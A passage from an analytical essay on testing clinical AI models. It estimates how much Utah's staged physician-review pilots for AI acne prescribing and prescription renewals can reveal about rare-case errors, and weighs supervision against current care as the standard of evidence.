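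Sample size is a bigger problem for ethical cases than for diagnosis, because there are far fewer famous ethical dilemmas than diseases. A model that passed altered versions of 30 independent dilemmas could still fail about 10% of the time. Past ethics consultations could provide more cases. A hospital could give a model the original notes and check whether it correctly identified who had consented, who had objected and what remained undecided. This test wouldn't require anyone to agree on what the doctors should have done.

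### What Utah's acne pilot could detect

Regulators in Utah have already approved a plan that loosens oversight as the number of patients grows. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Nolla Health's system issues adults' initial prescriptions for acne treatments. In the first stage, a physician approves every prescription for up to 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, the system prescribes on its own for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

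The table shows what a stage without any errors would establish, if reviewers caught every mistake and 5% of patients had a decisive unusual fact:

| Stage | Patients | Highest error rate still plausible, all patients | Unusual cases expected | Highest error rate still plausible, unusual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 3% | 5 | 45% |
| Second | 500 | 0.6% | 25 | 11% |

The first stage would reveal little about unusual cases because it would include only five. A system that failed 30% of such cases would have a 17% chance of getting all five right. If reviewers caught only 60% of its errors, the chance that they would see none would rise to 37%. The second stage would almost certainly reveal a failure rate this high, but by then the system would be prescribing before anyone checked. An error that affected one patient in 1,000 would have only a 39% chance of appearing among 500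 patients.

Reviewers can also miss an error because they lack the relevant fact. The system uses facial photographs and structured clinical data. If a patient's form has no question about something that rules out a treatment, a physician who reviews the same form won't know about it either.

The pilot also limits possible harm by excluding severe acne and oral drugs and by letting the system choose only from preapproved treatments. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prevents the company from disclaiming liability for harm that the system's outputs cause. These limits make the small samples easier to accept than they would be for chest pain. But a successful acne pilot would be weak evidence for extending the same schedule to more dangerous conditions.

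Utah used a similar approach in an earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. With no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be 1.2%. Once sampling begins, an error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals would appear in the sample about once in every 10,000 renewals.

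The state's medical licensing board objected to this pilot in April 2026 and recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in its reply that the system must pass cases with conflicting information to a physician. This safeguard helps when the system detects the conflict, but a familiar-pattern error often means that it hasn't, so the rule may fail in the cases where a physician is most needed.

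Hooper Lundy also describes data in which reported incidents carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients. That is reassuring about the errors people found, but the comparison was with supervising clinicians' decisions, so it could miss errors the clinicians shared.

Oversight schedules like these would be more informative if regulators counted unusual cases as well as patients. If 5% of cases are unusual, collecting 300 of them would take about 6,000 patients. Testing the acne system on 300 altered cases before launch would be faster. Nolla's agreement already allows it to share de-identified data with vetted outside auditors for statistical validation, and the auditors could use those records to write the altered cases.

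### Supervision or current care as the standard

People who accept all these tests may still disagree about what evidence to require before giving a model a larger clinical role. Rao and colleagues argue that the most responsible role for current models is supervised use on tasks with little uncertainty. For familiar-pattern errors, this would mean keeping models in a supporting role until their scores held up on altered cases. The main argument for this view is that one model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of clinics, while doctors differ in what they overlook.

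The alternative is to judge a model against the care patients receive now. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, argues that AI will matter most when it helps people get care they would otherwise go without. For these patients, the relevant comparison may be months of waiting or no treatment. Keeping out an imperfect model also has a downside, which in the first calculation was four additional errors per 1,000 cases.

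Current care is the better standard, because a model can do worse on altered cases than on standard ones and still make fewer mistakes than the available doctors. Requiring that scores not drop on altered cases would exclude such a model, even if it would benefit patients. But the comparison has to cover unusual cases, and the large studies of 2026 don't report those separately. MAI-DxO's lead over physicians is a strong reason to run a hospital trial, but it doesn't establish that patients would be safer when an unusual fact determines the right decision.

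Until that evidence exists, requiring a clinician to approve the answers is reasonable where a mistake could cause serious harm. Hospitals and regulators should state in advance what result would end the requirement, so that it doesn't become permanent by default. They should also measure how many errors the clinicians catch, since a clinician who rarely notices mistakes adds cost and delay without improving safety much.
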